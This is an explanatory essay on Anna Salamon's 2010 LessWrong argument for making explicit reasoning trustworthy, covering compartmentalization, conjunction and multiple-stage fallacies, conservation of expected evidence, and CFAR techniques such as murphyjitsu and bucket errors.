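# Anna Salamon's "Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy" and when to act on explicit arguments

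## Why thinking a question through can make people act worse

Anna Salamon posted her essay *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* on 29 October 2010 to LessWrong, a community blog about how people reason and how to reason better. At the time, she worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the prospect of machines more capable than people. Wood (2009), summarizing one of her talks in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, gave her title as research fellow. She argues that many people hesitate to trust explicit reasoning because they have not built the skills that make it trustworthy, and that some simple strategies can help.

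Explicit reasoning is thinking in stated steps, from premises a person can put into words to a conclusion. Someone who chooses between renting and buying a flat by writing down the costs of each and adding them up is reasoning explicitly, while a cook who tastes the soup and adds salt is not. LessWrong's *Explicit Reasoning*, the site's reference page on the term, gives two advantages: other people can inspect and correct the steps, and the steps chain together easily, so a reasoner can reach conclusions that are far from obvious. But because the steps chain so easily, a reasoner can also reach conclusions far from anything he has checked.

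The idea of "near mode" and "far mode" comes from psychology. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) treated distance in time, space, social relation and likelihood as forms of distance from the self here and now, and proposed that people picture distant things more abstractly. For example, if you ask a friend in March to help you move house in June, he might agree out of loyalty, but on the morning of the move he thinks about the sofa and the stairs. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about the idea under the shorter names on his blog Overcoming Bias, in posts such as *Near-Far Summary*. Salamon uses the terms more loosely than the psychologists do, with near mode meaning concrete, felt expectation about what will happen and far mode meaning abstract, verbal belief.

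Compartmentalization is keeping a belief from affecting other beliefs and actions that it bears on. For example, a student may hold a bowling ball that hangs from a rope up to her chin and then let it go. The law of conservation of energy implies that the ball can't swing back far enough to hit her, but she may still flinch when it returns, even if she knows the law.

### Blind spots that protect

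A year earlier, Phil Goetz had argued in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) that compartments can keep people safe. He began with the writer A. J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible. Jacobs found many of the rules impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow, and this seemed to trouble very few of the Americans who call the Bible the word of God.

In Goetz's explanation, which borrows from medicine, every culture has dangerous memes (ideas that spread from person to person) and also "antibodies", his term for habits of overlooking what those ideas imply. People who grow up in a religion learn to wall off its inconvenient parts, explain them away or forget them, and their community settles without discussion which rules a member may ignore. New converts haven't learned to do this. Goetz remembered hearing missionaries, when he was growing up, tell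 of converts in remote places who read the Bible for the first time and then refused to take lessons from women, or decided that everyone in the village must confess every sin against everyone else. Listeners laughed a little at the converts' naivety, but Goetz thought the converts were only reading the text literally.

These antibodies are often highly illogical. The American belief in equality coexisted for generations with slavery, and with laws that kept women and people without property from voting, because citizens had blind spots that let them accept both. A person who starts to reason carefully may remove the blind spot before the dangerous idea, and is then free to follow that idea wherever it leads. So removing one error can make someone's thinking worse. As rough remedies, Goetz suggested taking care when you find yourself departing from everyone around you, and treating disgust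 at your own conclusion as a warning.

Converts are weaker evidence than Goetz suggested. A commenter on his post pointed out that adult conversion is a choice and zealous people are more likely to make it, so converts could be more zealous than born members without anyone having lost an immunity. The missionary stories are secondhand childhood memories. Goetz also applied the theory to Islamist terrorists, but he misreported figures from *The Madrassa Myth* (Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey, The New York Times, 2005) as attendance at Western colleges, when they covered attendance at any college. These problems don't refute the mechanism, since the history of American equality doesn't depend on converts, but Goetz gave little reason to think it is common.

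### From the warship to "safety skills"

Salamon started from the opposite concern, that people think too little. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, The New Atlantis reported, she complained that people act from habit and social role when a little strategic thinking would serve their goals much better. In *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, a LessWrong post from September 2010, Salamon (2010) argued that many of the site's techniques for holding accurate beliefs work by breaking down mental compartments, and that applying them to more of the mind would help people get what they want. She wrote that some compartments form by accident, because new information doesn't reach every belief it bears on. Others form because they flatter us or spare us pain. For example, a lifelong two-finger typist stays sure that his method is fine, and an unpaid bill gets harder to think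 about the longer it waits.

A reader asked her to deal with a point that another user, rwallace, had made elsewhere on the site. Human thought has compartments for the same reason a warship does, rwallace had written: they limit the spread of damage. The example was a biochemist whose book against gradual evolution fell apart, in rwallace's judgment, after five minutes' thought. Had the man kept his religious faith away from his work, he would have avoided a gross professional error. And since nearly everyone holds at least one idea that would do harm if taken seriously, nearly everyone needs the bulkheads. (Another user retorted that compartments protect people from their successes as well.)

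Salamon agreed that thinking a question through carries this risk. She replied that someone who believes in hell but rarely thinks about it behaves fairly normally, while someone who works out the expected consequences might let fear of hell govern everything. She thought the harm came when people let a new claim overwrite what they already know, as when a reader of simplified evolutionary psychology disregards his own experience of dating. She recommended keeping the old knowledge in view. She also suggested asking what most people would do, or what you would do if your beliefs were more compartmentalized, and then doing that if it seems likely to turn out better. One commenter had done something similar after losing a belief in God, keeping the old ethics until there were good reasons to change parts of it, and so came through a nihilist period without much harm.

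Someone, Salamon added, should write a full post on the relevant "safety skills". About six weeks later she wrote it herself.

### The October argument

Salamon described people who avoid thinking about a question because their conclusion might be wrong, rather than because it might hurt. A believer won't question her religion in case she argues herself out of it and goes to hell. Someone with a rule against walking alone at night won't examine the rule in case he reasons his way into danger. Salamon admitted to the same hesitation over Pascal's wager (the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet, however unlikely God is) and over the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. She used the name Ostrich Theory for the view behind this avoidance, which is that we act more sensibly if we don't think further. She argued in five steps, first for taking the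 theory seriously and then for rejecting it.

1. Most people's abstract beliefs are poor guides to action.
2. This does little harm, because abstract beliefs rarely drive what people do. Habit, emotion and imitation do that, and people make up the reasons afterwards.
3. A person who does act on abstract beliefs is therefore at risk.
4. Fear of this risk keeps people from thinking things through.
5. Learnable skills reduce the risk.

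Her most striking example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who wrote what she called an interesting treatise on technology and human life, and who killed three people with bombs. Salamon thought his beliefs were "an ordinary amount of crazy" but his readiness to act on them was unusual. To show that ordinary beliefs could also lead to extreme behavior, she imagined a Christian who acts on everything he professes. He might give away all his possessions, put heaven and hell ahead of every other concern, and rejoice at the death of a child who had probably gone to heaven. Most Christians do none of this, and on her account habit stops them. In 2009 she had treated the hold of habit as a waste, but here she treats it as a protection too.

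The rest of her list includes early Communists and friends so strict about literal truth that they refused to click on the user agreements for video games. She credited many of the points in this section to Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute. A commenter under Goetz's post had already relayed a related idea of Vassar's, that nerds are people who failed to learn the nonverbal rules of adulthood, which differ from the verbal ones.

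A list like this shows that theory can lead people to act badly, but not how often, because Salamon made no matching list of people whose theories led them to act better than their neighbors. The Americans in Goetz's own example, who took equality literally and concluded that slavery had to end, could belong on one. Salamon's claim that skills reduce the risk rests only on argument, mainly a comparison with a friend who is often wrong but whose advice does no harm once you know his limitations.

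One reader in the October thread had suspected the Singularity Institute of nutty explicit reasoning because it focused on an intelligence explosion. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) describes this as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Salamon's essay eased the reader's suspicion a fair amount. It is decent evidence that she knew of the hazard in explicit reasoning, but it isn't evidence for or against the forecast of an intelligence explosion.

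### Objections from the thread

The user cousin_it doubted that Salamon's cases involve unusual reasoning. In cousin_it's view, people who keep kosher or die in religious wars are putting ideals ahead of personal gain, and their problem is that they act too much on their stated values. Reasoning about one's own interests needs no such precautions, cousin_it argued, because people drop whatever doesn't help. Vassar strongly disagreed, replying that people do die in religious wars because of abnormally explicit reasoning. Another reader supported him with the example of the Catholic Church's opposition to condoms during the AIDS epidemic. This reader argued that defenders of the position began with a good principle about human life but, for the sake of consistency, applied it where conscience should have stopped them. Others thought that group loyalty explains more wars than theology does.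 One participant complained that nobody had made clear what "abnormally explicit" meant, and without a definition the disagreement about the wars is unlikely to be settled.

The two diagnoses may overlap more than either side allowed. In *You Don't Rule The World*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson observed that people in far mode give more weight to basic values and less to practical constraints. If so, people who act on abstract beliefs will often be acting on their ideals too. The exemption for self-interest also looks doubtful. Another commenter in the thread had reasoned their way into joining a multi-level marketing company, where members profit by recruiting further members. "It was all very logical," the commenter recalled, while friends and family could answer only with rules of thumb. The commenter lost a year and most of those friends. They did eventually quit, as cousin_it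 would predict, but only after months of doubt, finally prompted by a book that the company itself had recommended.

Another complaint was about Salamon's examples of Ostrich Theory, which included advice to take the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, and advice not to second-guess expert systems. A reader called this a bit unfair, since such advice is about how far to trust your own thoughts relative to other sources. The reader was right, because someone can defer to a doctor after thinking about whose judgment is more reliable. Salamon's own remedy requires this kind of thinking. She wanted people to compare the track records of their theories, their intuitions and outside experts, and then rely on whichever does best in the case at hand.

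One commenter in the thread also openly defended Ostrich Theory itself, arguing that few people in a Western society end up much better or worse off than those around them, so one might as well pick some colleagues who live tolerable lives and copy their beliefs and actions. Another user answered that copying works only while enough other people are trying to get the right answer. The defender conceded that the policy is useless to anyone with an unusual aim, such as utilitarian charity. Scott Alexander later named a similar but more careful view "epistemic learned helplessness."

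Another reader objected that sound reasoning to a true conclusion may still do more harm than good. A man who investigates his parents' pasts may end up with a more accurate opinion of them and a broken family. An observant believer who decides that the observances are superstition must either pretend or face the community's judgment. A commenter on the September post had made a similar point about golfers, who supposedly play better when they anticipate a perfect shot. Salamon answered that picturing the shot and striving for it is an aim, which is neither true nor false, while a prediction is something you would bet money on, and the golfer doesn't need a false one. That seems a good reply about golf, but it doesn't help the believer. Safety skills don't help either, because they guard against wrong conclusions and the believer's may be right. Salamon had mentioned fear of social censure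 in a footnote as a separate reason why people avoid thinking, and her argument doesn't remove that reason.

One commenter cited the economist Steven Landsburg, who also observed that Christians do not act as though heaven and hell were real, but concluded that they generally do not believe what they claim to believe. Whether he is right depends partly on what belief is. If believing something means fitting it into the rest of one's picture of the world and acting accordingly, then most churchgoers do not believe in hell. A reply in the thread noted that this definition may be too strong, because most people have things they would say they believe but never apply. Landsburg's reading changes Salamon's diagnosis more than her warning. On his view, the danger comes when a person begins to believe a sentence he had only been repeating, which is roughly what happened to Goetz's converts.

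Salamon proposed five habits for people who want to keep thinking despite the danger: recognizing implicit knowledge (what habits, customs and gut expectations get right without stated reasons), planning for errors in their best-guess models, being wary of rapid changes of belief, updating their near-mode expectations along with their far-mode beliefs, and letting raw motivation, emotion and behavior determine at least part of their priorities.

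## Checking the argument itself: planning for error and distrusting quick changes of mind

Salamon based her confidence mainly on a comparison with a friend who is often wrong. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, she wrote that people who know such a friend's limitations don't have to silence him, because they can listen and treat his advice with caution. For example, if he is reliable about cars and hopeless about shares, you can let him talk about both and follow only his advice on cars. She thought the same holds for any pattern of reasoning whose limits you know.

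In a footnote, Salamon wrote that someone named Carl had reminded her of a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and her colleague, that studies show people can't do this. She replied only that keeping explicit track of when the friend is accurate, and of when explicit models have led to good actions, "should at least help."

### Whether people can discount what they hear

The footnote doesn't name the studies, but they were probably the ones Yudkowsky described in his essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* In them, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested two old accounts of belief. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it, while Spinoza thought that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and reject it only afterwards, if at all. If Spinoza was right, distracted people should end up believing false statements,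 because they never get as far as rejecting them.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, had people read crime reports that crawled across a screen. The color of the text showed whether each statement was true or false. In some reports the false statements made the crime look worse, and in others they excused it. Some readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in strings of numbers, which divided their attention. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years.

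Busy readers recommended an average sentence of 11.15 years when the statements labeled false made the crime look worse, and 5.83 years when they excused it. Readers who could pay attention recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. The false statements therefore shifted the average sentence by more than five years among busy readers and by one year among the others.

Later work has made Spinoza's account look too simple. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, Street and Kingstone found that people tend to answer "true" only when they can't answer "unsure", and Nadarevic and Erdfelder argued that this tendency is just a habit of guessing "true". Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's early experiments with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true more often than true claims for false when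 the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. Some philosophers, including Mandelbaum (2014), still side with Spinoza. The experiment on prison sentences is better evidence for their view, as *Belief* points out, because its readers went on to reason from the false statements.

Research on corrected misinformation supports Salamon more. In one experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people read a correction of a false claim they had not seen before. Those who read it without distraction later believed the claim less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Among those who were distracted while reading, the correction neither reduced nor increased belief in the claim. So hearing a false claim seems fairly safe if you are paying attention and someone tells you at the time that it is false.

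An argument you have made yourself has no such label. It also usually looks plausible to you, and Vorms and colleagues found that the falsehoods people accepted were plausible ones. The commenter who had joined a multi-level marketing company thought Salamon too dismissive of this danger, writing that everyone's mind has biases that others can exploit and that "being able to enumerate them doesn't grant you immunity." But the commenter also thought that a detailed study of Scientology, taken up a couple of years later, would have given some protection against the marketing scheme. If so, knowing how a particular kind of trap works may help more than knowing a list of biases, which is close to what Salamon meant by knowing when the friend is wrong.

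### Long chains

Salamon's second habit is planning for errors in your best-guess models. She wrote that people are overconfident, overestimate the chance that several things are all true, and look mainly for evidence that they are right. As a result, theories that people are "almost certain" of are wrong pretty often.

Suppose a man's argument for opening a bakery has seven steps, including that the bank will lend, the ovens will arrive on time, and office workers will buy breakfast. If each step seems 90 percent likely and all seven must hold, the probabilities multiply to 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The whole plan feels likelier than that because each step seems likely on its own. At 80 percent each, the figure is about 21 percent.

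Each of these figures has to be conditional, meaning the probability of that step if all the earlier ones have held. For three steps the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

where P(B|A) is the probability of B given A. If the bank agrees to lend, for instance, it has presumably looked at the baker's figures and found them sound, so he should now be more confident about the breakfast trade than he was before.

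People's impressions don't follow this arithmetic well. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was outspoken, had majored in philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it.

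Professionals made a similar mistake about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, so the two events together seemed more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though the suspension could also happen without an invasion. Long arguments can seem strong for the same reason, since each step makes the next easier to believe even though it is also one more thing that can go wrong.

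Salamon claimed that people can learn to do better, and Tversky and Kahneman had some evidence on this. When undergraduates rated just the two statements about Linda, 82 percent made the error, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science still made the error. The training seems to have helped mainly when the problem was plain enough for students to see which rule applied.

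### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky later warned about the opposite mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where he criticized an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74 percent.

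Yudkowsky thought that forecasts of this kind go wrong in three ways. People don't adjust the later steps enough. A Trump who had already won the early contests was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. People also forget that there may be more than one route to the outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but according to LessWrong's reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. And people are reluctant to write down very high probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If each of the baker's seven steps deserves 98 percent, his plan has an 87 percent chance of success, but if he cautiously writes 90 percent for each, he gets only 48 percent.

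Yudkowsky said he had never used this style of reasoning and recommended that nobody else use it. His other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his figures were already conditional. He agreed that it is hard to imagine properly what you would think after a run of surprising successes. He also admitted that his first version had included so many categories of "other" failures that these alone came to 75 percent. But he defended the method, saying that businesses use it to estimate how many people who start a process, such as a purchase, will finish it, and that it works much better there than a single overall guess.

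Kaufman's argument is stronger. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the numbers people put into it, and Silver's failure is weak evidence about careful numbers. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported that Silver called his early Trump forecasts a big mistake and said they weren't based on a statistical model. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. People who refuse to do so are also left with the kind of overall impression that misled the forecasters in Istanbul.

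*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many ways something could happen can push its estimated probability too high. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 65 percent, but if each should have been given 2 percent, it is only about 18 percent. A sensible precaution is to estimate the conclusion's probability both directly and step by step, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

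### Salamon's remedies

Salamon's first remedy was to make predictions in as many ways as possible, using different theories, data sets, experts and disciplines. If the baker's own sums, the accounts of similar shops and a week of selling bread from a stall all support the same conclusion, one bad assumption is unlikely to have distorted all three. This works only to the extent that the sources are independent, since five advisers who learned the trade from the same book may all share its mistakes.

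When the lines of argument disagree, Salamon advised against giving up or taking a vote. Suppose one builder says a roof will cost $4,000 and another says $15,000. The average is $9,500, but if the second builder has seen rot in the beams and the first hasn't been up there, the average is wrong whichever builder is right. The disagreement is a reason to have the beams inspected. A vote is better than nothing when there's no time to find out more, but it ignores why the estimates differ.

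She also told readers to remember their past errors, then search for evidence against their own theory as hard as they would if their life depended on someone else's. One reader suggested checking for steps that seem too obvious to write down and words that change meaning partway through an argument, since these had caused most of the weird conclusions this reader had seen. "Authority", for example, can mean expertise or the right to use force, and an argument may establish the first and then assume the second without saying so. Another reader recommended checking whether a normally safe assumption still holds. For example, diving three feet into five feet of clear water won't normally break your neck, but it could if the water has frozen.

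Salamon's last remedy was to build safeguards, alternatives and reusable resources into plans. She had mentioned people who might risk their life savings on a business or an election result they were "99% confident" about. Such a person could bet a tenth of the savings instead, and the baker could rent his ovens or keep his old job two days a week. This is probably her most dependable remedy, because the others require people to notice something wrong with their own reasoning, and a spending limit protects them even if they never do. However, the baker who keeps his old job has less time to make the bakery succeed.

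### Rapid changes of belief

Salamon's third habit is for people whose beliefs swing back and forth with the argument they are considering or the person they last talked to. She wrote that accurate beliefs come from collecting all the available evidence evenly over a long time, without giving extra weight to whatever is in front of you. A sudden change can be reasonable, as when a medical test comes back positive. But someone who turns socialist in March, libertarian in May and socialist again in July probably hasn't come across that much new evidence. Salamon suggested looking for the emotion behind the swings. People who hate to disagree may need to practice disagreeing, and people who grab one theory after another may need to get used to not knowing.

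The mathematical rule behind this habit is the conservation of expected evidence. Your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold after seeing the evidence, with each weighted by how likely you are to end up there. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a new diet works, and you are about to read the best book in its favor. You think there is a 25 percent chance that the book makes a strong case, which would raise your belief to 60 percent. Otherwise your belief would drop to 20 percent, because a weak case in the best book counts against the diet. Your average belief after reading would be 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, the same as your current belief, so your estimates are consistent. If you expected to stay at 30 percent after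 a weak book, the average would be 37.5 percent, and you would need to revise at least one of your estimates.

Salamon overstated the rule when she wrote that you should never be able to predict which way your probabilities will move. In this example your belief will fall three times out of four, so you can predict the direction. But the fall is 10 points and the rise is 30, so the expected change is zero.

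Salamon argued from this rule that if reading X-ist books would predictably move you toward X, and you know such books exist, you should move toward X already. Several readers objected. One suspected that enough books, and enough time among people who believed them, would shift his views toward nearly anything, true or not. Another thought a simple book could convince them of many conflicting theories in economics and history, and Salamon's advice would have them move toward all of them at once. A third pointed out that most open questions have books on both sides, and that the only way to know what you would believe after reading them all is to read them.

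Experiments on repetition support the worry about immersion. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes a study in which people rated the truth of trivia statements over several sessions. They gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether true or false, and many later studies have found the same.

The commenter from the marketing company offered a counterexample. While campaigning against Scientology in 1995, the commenter learned so much about it that some former members refused to believe the commenter had never joined. Even so, the commenter never felt drawn to it. Someone replied that the commenter had learned this among Scientology's critics, and that friends inside the church might have had more success in drawing the commenter in. The commenter conceded the point.

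These objections undermine the advice but not the mathematics. If you expect to move from 30 percent to 50, your present and future beliefs are inconsistent, but you can't tell from the rule which is wrong. Suppose the diet book is so well written that it would bring you to 50 percent whether or not the diet works. Then being persuaded by it is no evidence about whether the diet works, and 50 percent is too high. But if you expect to reach 50 percent because you think the book contains good evidence you haven't seen, your current 30 percent is too low. One reader proposed amending the advice so that you move toward X only if you think the arguments you haven't met favor it on balance.

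A reply in the thread clarified that the advice was about changes for the better, and gave the example of people who move from one intellectual fad to the next, very enthusiastic each time. Their friends can often predict that they will drift back to their usual views, so they can probably predict it too. This prediction is based on their track record rather than on how persuasive a book is, so the objections don't undermine it. Someone on his fifth new enthusiasm in three years can expect it to fade as the other four did, and can at least wait a few months before quitting his job over it.

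## Checking the argument against intuition, and how CFAR taught it

Waiting a few months before acting on a new enthusiasm gives you time to fall back into your ordinary habits. Salamon's other three habits can help people who don't want to wait. They involve checking an argument, while it still seems convincing, against custom, gut feeling and what you actually want.

The first habit Salamon recommends is recognizing implicit knowledge. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, she told readers to notice when a habit or an outside custom is likely to work better than a plan they have reasoned out from scratch. She warned against judging a practice by the reasons people give for it. For example, a grandmother may say that kidney beans need a hard boil to drive out the bad air. She is wrong about the air, but undercooked kidney beans are poisonous, so the boiling keeps her family well.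 Salamon wanted people to judge practices, including traditional ones, by their track records, looking at how different groups act and what results they get.

A track record can be very simple. In 2012 Salamon and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a question-and-answer thread on LessWrong, a staff member wrote that for months he had believed he could get in and out of the pool building in under an hour, though it kept taking longer. He started writing down when he arrived and left, without trying to change anything else. Over two months, his average visit got about 15 minutes shorter.

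### Ghosts and Stalin's Russia

Salamon's fourth habit is updating near-mode expectations along with far-mode beliefs. Her examples show that either can be right. In one, borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander, a person knows in the abstract that there are no ghosts but fears them anyway. He should act on his abstract belief. In the other, a man who advocates Communism has a sinking feeling in his stomach as he tours Stalin's Russia, and he should pay attention to that feeling.

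Whether you act on the argument or the intuition, Salamon advised that you keep considering the other. She suggested asking what the feeling leads you to expect, and why, and then picturing your evidence against it as concretely as you can. The man who fears ghosts might picture all the guests who have slept in the old house and come down to breakfast. The Communist might ask himself what would happen if he slipped away from his guide and knocked on a door. If he expects nobody would dare talk to him, he has found a specific prediction that conflicts with his theory.

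These examples are easier to judge for readers than for the people in them, because readers know how they turned out. Both men have a belief and a bad feeling that contradicts it, and neither can tell from the feeling alone which is right. Salamon's answer was again to use track records, but this only helps when a track record exists.

### When intuition has earned trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views on when to trust intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense what was about to happen in a burning building, and Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the mistakes of confident people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has practiced in it for a long time with good feedback. They also agreed that feeling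 sure is poor evidence of being right. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of sick infants may well meet both conditions. A stock picker probably doesn't, even after a long career, because prices are so hard to predict.

Feedback is easy to overrate. For a while, CFAR's staff spent a lot of time on circling, a group exercise in which people tell each other what they notice and feel as they talk. In the 2019 thread, one instructor argued that this could train good intuitions about other people, because someone who guesses that you feel defensive finds out at once whether you agree. Said Achmiz, a LessWrong user, doubted that such answers were reliable, or that the skill would carry over to ordinary life. He added that the instructor had explained why circling should produce experts but had not checked whether it did. The instructor agreed that good feedback was only a reason to look further.

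Speculative arguments are harder to check against intuition. Salamon wrote in the thread that the further people need to extrapolate, the more they need reasoning, because they can't rely on received wisdom or feedback. So people's intuitions are least trained where arguments are most speculative. If someone hears a forecast about the next century and feels that the future can't be that weird, the feeling comes from a life in which nothing like the forecast has happened. Salamon gave this feeling as an example of a hunch that people mistake for knowledge.

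However, the forecaster has had no feedback either, so the man's inexperience is no reason to believe the forecast. The man may also have good intuitions about the parts of the argument that affect ordinary life. For example, he may have seen what happens to people who stop sleeping or borrow from all their friends for a cause, though he has never seen a superintelligent machine.

### Goals that aren't yours

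Salamon's fifth habit is letting raw motivation, emotion and behavior determine at least part of your priorities. She thought one of the most common ways people go wrong with theory is by adopting a "goal" that isn't theirs. For example, they say they care above all about abolishing suffering, or about their own well-being, but then find that they have no motivation to pursue that goal or that it leads them into actions they dread. Suppose a student decides that only reducing suffering matters and gives up the piano. If she then spends her evenings doing nothing instead of working for a charity, she probably wants other things too.

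Salamon admitted that people's concrete wants are often embarrassing. She noticed that she wanted to win arguments, though she would have thought better of herself if curiosity had driven her. But she thought concrete wants could also keep people steady. Someone hopelessly confused about the foundations of ethics will still want to pull a baby off the train tracks.

One reader commented that habit five "looks like a specific application of 1", because you can be mistaken about what your goal is. This fits the student, who was wrong about herself, but not Salamon's wish to win arguments, which she already knew about. She couldn't use a track record to decide how far to indulge that wish, because she would first have to decide which results were good.

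People's wants can also be worse than their theories. Another reader suspected that explicit reasoning had mattered less to the Nazi regime than the pleasure of feeling superior. Salamon wrote only that wants should determine "at least part" of a person's priorities, which leaves room to overrule bad ones. She didn't say how to identify them.

The same problem came up at CFAR's workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Adam Scholl, a staff member, reported that participants often asked whether they should replace their core goal with a list of "ethical" goals they had recently heard about. He thought they first needed to say what they meant by a good goal. They could mean one that society approves of, one that fits their current preferences, or one they would prefer after more time to think.

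### The inner simulator and murphyjitsu

CFAR also taught people to consult their intuition on purpose. It calls this faculty the inner simulator, which predicts what will happen when you picture a situation concretely. If you picture a wine glass falling onto a stone floor, you expect it to break without having to reason about it.

Murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law and jiu-jitsu, uses this faculty to test a plan. Suppose Maria plans to finish a grant application this month by working on it every Saturday morning. She first makes the plan specific enough to picture, such as working at the kitchen table at nine o'clock. Then she imagines that the month is over and she hasn't sent the application, and asks how surprised she is. If she isn't very surprised, she asks what went wrong. She may at once picture her sister phoning and talking until lunch, so she decides to work at the library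 with her phone off. Then she imagines failing again and pictures a referee who never sent his letter, so she writes to him today. She repeats this until failure would shock her.

Klein had earlier described a similar exercise for teams, the premortem, in which members imagine that their project has failed and write down why. The CFAR staff member who timed his swims gave a small example from packing for a camping trip, when he found himself picturing the next day and realized he had forgotten his spork.

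Maria's intuition should work well for both plans, since she has lived through hundreds of Saturdays and knows her sister. She could learn much less from a lack of surprise if she were planning a colony on Mars. Murphyjitsu fits Salamon's advice to ask what your near-mode expectations are, but that doesn't show that it came from her essay.

Another CFAR technique, internal double crux, is for people who feel torn. Suppose a man keeps meaning to accept a job abroad but never answers the email. He treats the impulse to go and the impulse to stay as two people with beliefs and goals, and writes down what each expects and why. He then looks for the belief that the disagreement depends on, which might be that his father will get sick while he is away. This closely matches what Salamon recommended in 2010 for disagreements between abstract beliefs and gut expectations. An instructor said in the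 thread that he relied on the technique because it had worked with many people, not because anyone had tested it rigorously. He added that such tools are occasionally useless or harmful.

### Bucket errors

A bucket error is treating two separate questions as one, so that a fact about the first seems to settle the second. According to LessWrong's reference page *Bucket Errors*, the term comes from Salamon's 2016 essay *"Flinching away from truth" is often about protecting the epistemology*.

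CFAR's handbook has a chapter on the idea, also called *Bucket Errors*. In its main example, a schoolgirl named Sally hands in a story, and her teacher praises it but points out that she misspelled "ocean". Sally insists she spelled it correctly. When the teacher suggests checking the dictionary, Sally bursts into tears and hides in a closet, shouting that she can too be a writer.

Sally has put "Did I spell the word correctly?", "Do I write well?" and "Can I become a writer?" in one mental "bucket", so they must all have the same answer. She assumes, without noticing, that a spelling mistake would mean she can't be a writer. She refuses to believe that she can't, so she denies the mistake. She would do better to reject the assumption, but as long as she can't see it, denying a spelling mistake does less harm than giving up writing.

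The remedy is to separate the questions. The handbook recommends that people who notice themselves flinching from information ask what would be bad about believing it and how strongly it implies what they fear. If a fact seems to force them to do something, they can consider the fact and still decide not to do it. A person can also have too many buckets. One workshop graduate had stored every compliment separately and had no bucket for the question "am I well-liked?" The graduate deliberately collected these memories under that question and then reported better mood and self-esteem.

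This revises Salamon's 2010 account of why people avoid certain thoughts, which distinguished people who fear an unpleasant conclusion from people who fear an inaccurate one. Sally seems to fear an unpleasant fact, but she is also protecting herself from a false conclusion. Salamon also changed how she responded to her own flinches. In the 2016 essay, she recalled that she used to disapprove of them and make herself think about the painful thing anyway, but now she first tried to find out what the flinch was for.

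The new account also helps with some of the 2010 examples. A man can keep following his rule against walking alone at night while he examines it, because whether the rule is well founded and whether he should go out tonight are separate questions. But not every flinch protects someone from a mistake. A man who leaves a bank statement unopened may just not want to see the number. The handbook says the idea has no formal research behind it, though it has resonated with most of CFAR's alumni.

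In *Buckets and memetic immune disorders*, a LessWrong user connected bucket errors to Phil Goetz's argument that reasoning can spread bad ideas. The user wrote that reasoning merges buckets. Once you are convinced that P implies Q, a mistake about P also becomes a mistake about Q. People who sense this may resist reasoning altogether, but they have less to fear if they know how to separate the buckets again.

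That is a reasonable answer for people like Sally, whose distress is a sign that something is wrong. It helps Goetz's converts less, because they followed their new beliefs without any sign of distress and so had no flinch to investigate.

### Common sense and the singularity

In December 2019, Salamon wrote that her best description of CFAR was the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios." Singularity scenarios are futures in which AI far beyond human ability quickly transforms the world. She thought taking them seriously often disorients people more than losing a deeply held childhood religion does.

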